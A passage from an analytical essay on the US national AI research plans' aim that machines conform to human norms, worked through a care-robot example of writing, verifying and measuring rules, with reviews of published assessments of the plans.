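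The other fault is worse. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule stops the robot from calling for the very person who most needs help. The remedy is to count a refusal only if the person is responsive. That requires a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply, so the engineers have to go back and add it to their list. With both repairs, the second line of the rule becomes:

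UNLESS that person is responsive and does not assent, THEN DO NOT CALL for 1 minute

The revised rule has a weakness that Calinescu and colleagues do not mention. The ban ends after one minute, and nothing in the rule then stops the robot from calling while the woman is still saying no. The original rule had the same gap, but only after four minutes. An exception for fires would have removed the conflict without shortening the ban. One of the tools can search for harms that a set of rules fails to prevent, but people have to list those harms first.

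Resolving conflicts between rules becomes a lot of work as the rules accumulate. Three rules make 3 pairs that might conflict, and 200 rules make 19,900. A computer can check every pair, but people have to settle each conflict it finds.

### Implementing it

The engineers next connect each term in the rule to something in the robot. "Someone is on the floor" becomes the output of a fall detector, and "assents" becomes the result of a short conversation. The engineers train the robot on examples that follow the rule and examples that break it. They also add a guardrail, separate software that blocks forbidden actions, much like Arkin's governor. Because it is separate, engineers can change a rule later without fully retraining the robot.

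Calinescu and colleagues describe a guardrail that blocks the call unless the user assents or something more urgent, such as a smoke alarm, takes priority. This is close to an exception for fires, and it protects a refusal better than the written rule does. Taken literally, though, it would also block a call for an unconscious woman, the fault they had just fixed. The slip is harmless in a short summary, but someone could die if the robot's software repeated it.

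Timing is another difficulty. A robot's software makes decisions in fractions of a second, but a person's consent may hold for days or weeks. If the woman said on Monday that she never wants an ambulance, the engineers have to decide whether the robot should ask her again when she falls on Thursday.

### Verifying the machine

For the last task, the engineers draw up a model of the robot's design, and software checks whether the model can ever break a rule. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the engineers mistakenly design the robot to finish its current job before it responds to an emergency. The software finds a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot abandons the pasta only after three minutes, and the user takes two more to agree to a call, so the call goes out after five minutes instead of four. Once the engineers have fixed the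 design and it passes, other tools can turn the model into code for the robot.

This check used the original rule, but the revised one has the same four-minute limit, so the faulty design would break that too.

The proof applies only to the model, in which the robot notices the fall. It doesn't cover a case where the real camera misses a woman who has fallen behind the sofa. Engineers would have to test the camera in real rooms to find out how often that happens.

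### Norms that do not fit the rule language

The four tasks show that the 2016 aim could work for some norms. If people can write a norm as a rule about things a machine can detect, an engineer can design to the rule and a tester can check the design. But the published example contains only three rules for one prototype, and Calinescu and colleagues use it to illustrate the method. They don't report testing how often the robot respected a refusal in somebody's home.

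Queuing in a bakery would be harder. If a customer steps outside to take a phone call, the others may let her back in, depending on how long she was gone and whether she asked anyone to keep her place. An engineer could add an "unless" for each of these conditions and still miss others. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge the problem, quoting Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for "every conceivable set of circumstances". There are no formal criteria yet for when a set of rules is good enough, and they want researchers to develop them.

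They also accept that the work may fail. They would cancel it if the people involved could not agree on the rules or if the robot would need abilities that nobody can build, and they count cancellation as a good outcome. By that standard, a driverless car should not go on the road if its designers cannot choose between 65 and 72 miles per hour.

Developers of large language models avoid much of this labor by stating norms in ordinary prose. But in *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that prose lacks the structure a system needs to reason reliably about norms, so developers have to keep patching vague principles that fail in new situations.

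Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to represent values and norms together with the reasons behind them. A care robot built this way might work out that assent matters because people should make their own decisions, and that an unconscious woman has not made one. Nobody would then have to find and repair that fault. However, Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

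### Responsibility and progress

The four tasks help a developer decide whether one machine is ready to use. A government research plan covers a whole field over many years, so it also raises the question of who is responsible for the work and how they would measure progress.

Choosing the measure takes some thought even for a single norm. Suppose researchers stage 100 falls in front of the care robot. In 40 of them the person agrees to a call, in 40 the person refuses and in 20 the person does not respond. A robot that always calls for help behaves correctly 60 times, although it ignores every refusal. If the next version respects all 40 refusals but also fails to call for the 20 people who do not respond, its score rises to 80. An agency would have to count unwanted calls and missed calls separately, because the total alone would make this change look like progress.

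The three plans answer the five questions as follows.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determining: which norms? | Existing laws, social norms and ethics in general | Same text, plus advice to consult experts in each field | Values, rights and risks instead of norms |
| Validating: what if they conflict? | Research on resolving conflicts, with no order of priority | Same text | Research on resolving conflicts, with a warning about definitions of fairness |
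| Implementing: how to build it? | Four approaches to architecture, and training on labeled cases | Same text, plus transparency and explainability | Values in design |
| Verifying: how to check it? | Verifiable conformity as an aim, with no test | Same text, with no test | A request for metrics for fairness, privacy and other values |
| Who is responsible, and what counts as progress? | No lead agency and no measure for norms | Coordinating committees, but no measure for norms | Metrics for investment, awards and programs, but none for norms |

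The 2016 plan does best on implementation, where it gives researchers several approaches to try. The National Science and Technology Council at least recognized that norms have to be chosen, and quoted a line from an open letter on AI research about the need for builders to "decide what good behavior means in each application domain". The Council did not say who should decide for any domain.

The bottom row is the weakest in all three columns. In 2016 the council devoted Strategy 6 to measurement and listed qualities that standard metrics should cover, including accuracy, explainability, unintended bias, economic impact and comparison with human performance. The list omits following norms. The council did not mean the list to be complete, so this may be an oversight, but nobody corrected it by giving Strategy 3 its own measure.

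### Published verdicts on the plan

Published assessments of the plan as a whole are much easier to find than assessments of the norms sentence. *Artificial intelligence research strategy of the United States*, by Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) of the University of Houston, is the most detailed. It examines the 2016 plan and the 2019 update. They submitted the article in April 2023, before the council released another update in May, and it appeared in August.

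Gursoy and Kakadiaris broadly approved of the plan and made six recommendations for improving it:

- fund research on cause and effect in AI, and on combining systems that reason with symbols and systems that learn from data
- study how people can oversee AI systems and change their decisions
- rewrite Strategy 3
- study the risks of AI well enough for others to rate, certify and insure AI systems
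- train people who can combine AI with the social sciences
- include civil society organizations in research partnerships

They objected that Strategy 3's three research challenges (fairness and transparency, ethical AI, and architectures for ethical AI) "largely overlap without clear and intuitive distinctions". The complaint is reasonable, because a researcher who built a monitor to stop a bank's program from discriminating could apply under any of the three.

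They proposed to reorganize Strategy 3 around accountability, including responsibility, explainability, robustness and fairness, and to link it to the strategy on measurement. The link would have helped with the fifth question. But their list does not mention norms, so a Strategy 3 rewritten this way might well have lost the sentence on norms, as the council's own rewrite did.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris's recommendation about insurance is also relevant to measurement, though they did not connect it to norms. They wrote that nobody could yet estimate the probability and severity of harm from AI systems well enough for insurers to set prices. An insurer of care robots would want to know how many times in 10,000 falls the robot fails to call for help when someone needs it, and what each failure costs. It would probably care less about unwanted ambulances, and not at all about rudeness. Insurance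 could therefore produce good measures for norms that are expensive to break, but none for other norms.

Lewis-Burke Associates, a government relations firm, published an earlier assessment for academic researchers, *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D* (2019), six days after the 2019 update. It found that the update "does not deviate significantly" from the 2016 plan on ethical, legal and societal concerns. That is true of the body of Strategy 3, which the council reprinted. The firm also noticed the new request for technical means of addressing these concerns, but not the removal of the norms sentence from the summary.

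In his executive order of February 2019, President Trump called for more investment in AI research, but according to the firm Lewis-Burke Associates, the order contained no request for additional money and no proposal for specific mechanisms. An agency that wanted to study how robots should behave in corridors would have had to take the money from something else.

MITRE judged the 2016 plan "technically accurate" in its reply to the 2018 consultation, while asking for specific outcomes and lead agencies.

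None of these three assessments quotes the norms sentence or addresses whether machines could meet it. The complaint about overlap comes closest, since one of the overlapping parts is the request for systems that conform to social norms. But Gursoy and Kakadiaris objected to how the council arranged the research topics and did not discuss whether conformity was possible or desirable. Neither their approval of the plan nor their criticism of it therefore shows what they thought of the sentence.

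### The case against the sentence, and the reply

The main objection to the norms sentence is that nobody could act on it. The council did not choose any norms, say how to resolve conflicts between them, provide a way to measure progress or make any agency responsible. Agencies could therefore claim that almost any project served the aim. If one agency paid for a robot that greets visitors and another paid for a program that explains loan refusals, both could report progress on Strategy 3, and nobody could show that either was wrong.

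The reply is that a research plan identifies problems, and researchers write a specification later, once they know enough. The council said in effect that this was its intention. It left research agendas to the agencies, called conformity to norms a very challenging task, and asked others to draw up detailed roadmaps.

This is a good reply on the choice of norms, because a hospital robot and a military drone need different rules. The National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon are better placed to work out those rules than a task force with four months to write a plan. Even the people who wrote the care robot's rule, who knew the users and the machine, had to make two corrections to it.

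The council handled conflicts between norms fairly well by admitting that it had no solution and making the problem a subject for research. A fixed order of priority, such as law before custom, would have been easy to write down in 2016 but might have been wrong in many cases that nobody had yet considered.

Being too precise too early was also risky. If the council had required researchers to write every norm in formal logic, for example, it might have kept federal money away from work on norms stated in prose, which large language models made practical a few years later.

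The reply is weaker on responsibility. A plan can leave the methods open and still give someone the job of reporting on them, but none of the committees the council described in 2019 had that job for norms.

### How anyone would know that the research had succeeded

The reply does not explain why the plan has no measure of success for norms. A cancer research plan does not have to specify which molecule will work, because doctors can measure success by counting how many patients are alive after five years. Nobody could make a similar count in 2026 to find out whether research under Strategy 3 had succeeded.

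The National Science and Technology Council knew how useful such counts are. Under Strategy 6, it praised the Text Retrieval Conference, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology started in 1992 to compare programs that search documents. More than 250 groups have taken part, and the council reported that the conference's shared data had been credited with reviving research in the field. The institute gave the groups the same documents and a common way of comparing results, but let them decide how to build their programs.

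Like norms, a document's relevance to a search is partly a matter of human judgment, although norms are less clear-cut than documents. The council wrote that benchmarks must include ways of establishing "ground truth", meaning the correct answers. For a norm, the correct answer depends on what the people in the situation accept, and researchers can ask them.

One possible test would use the council's idea of comparison with human performance. Researchers could film hospital porters and robots pulling the same carts down the same corridor, then replace both with plain moving shapes so that viewers could not tell porters from robots. They could ask patients and nurses whether the one pulling the cart had done anything wrong. If these viewers objected to 4 of every 100 porters and 11 of every 100 robots, the robots would still fall short of the human standard. Researchers could repeat the test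 every year.

The council could have asked for such a test without specifying how a robot should behave, because nobody would have to write down the norms for corridors first. The test also fits the norms sentence closely, because the same people would judge robots by the standard they apply to porters.

The test would not capture apologies, since viewers see only moving shapes, or objections to having a robot there at all, since the robots are hidden. It would also work badly for rare but serious failures, such as knocking over one patient in 50,000, and for formal norms that people tolerate others breaking. Viewers might well approve of a driverless car that keeps up with traffic at 72 mph, so someone would have to check separately whether it was breaking the speed limit. But an imperfect measure for a few ordinary places would have given agencies something to improve.

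After Congress required metrics, the National Science and Technology Council proposed some in 2023, but they measure how much research the government supports, not whether machines follow human norms. If agencies doubled their spending on ethics, that would count as a success by these metrics even if robots still pushed in front of people.

Without a measure or a responsible agency, it is also hard to tell what the plan achieved. Calinescu and colleagues came closer than most to meeting the council's request, a decade after it was made. But they work at universities in Britain and Canada, and they thank funders in those two countries and no American agency. The request may have influenced them indirectly, or they may have reached the same problem on their own.
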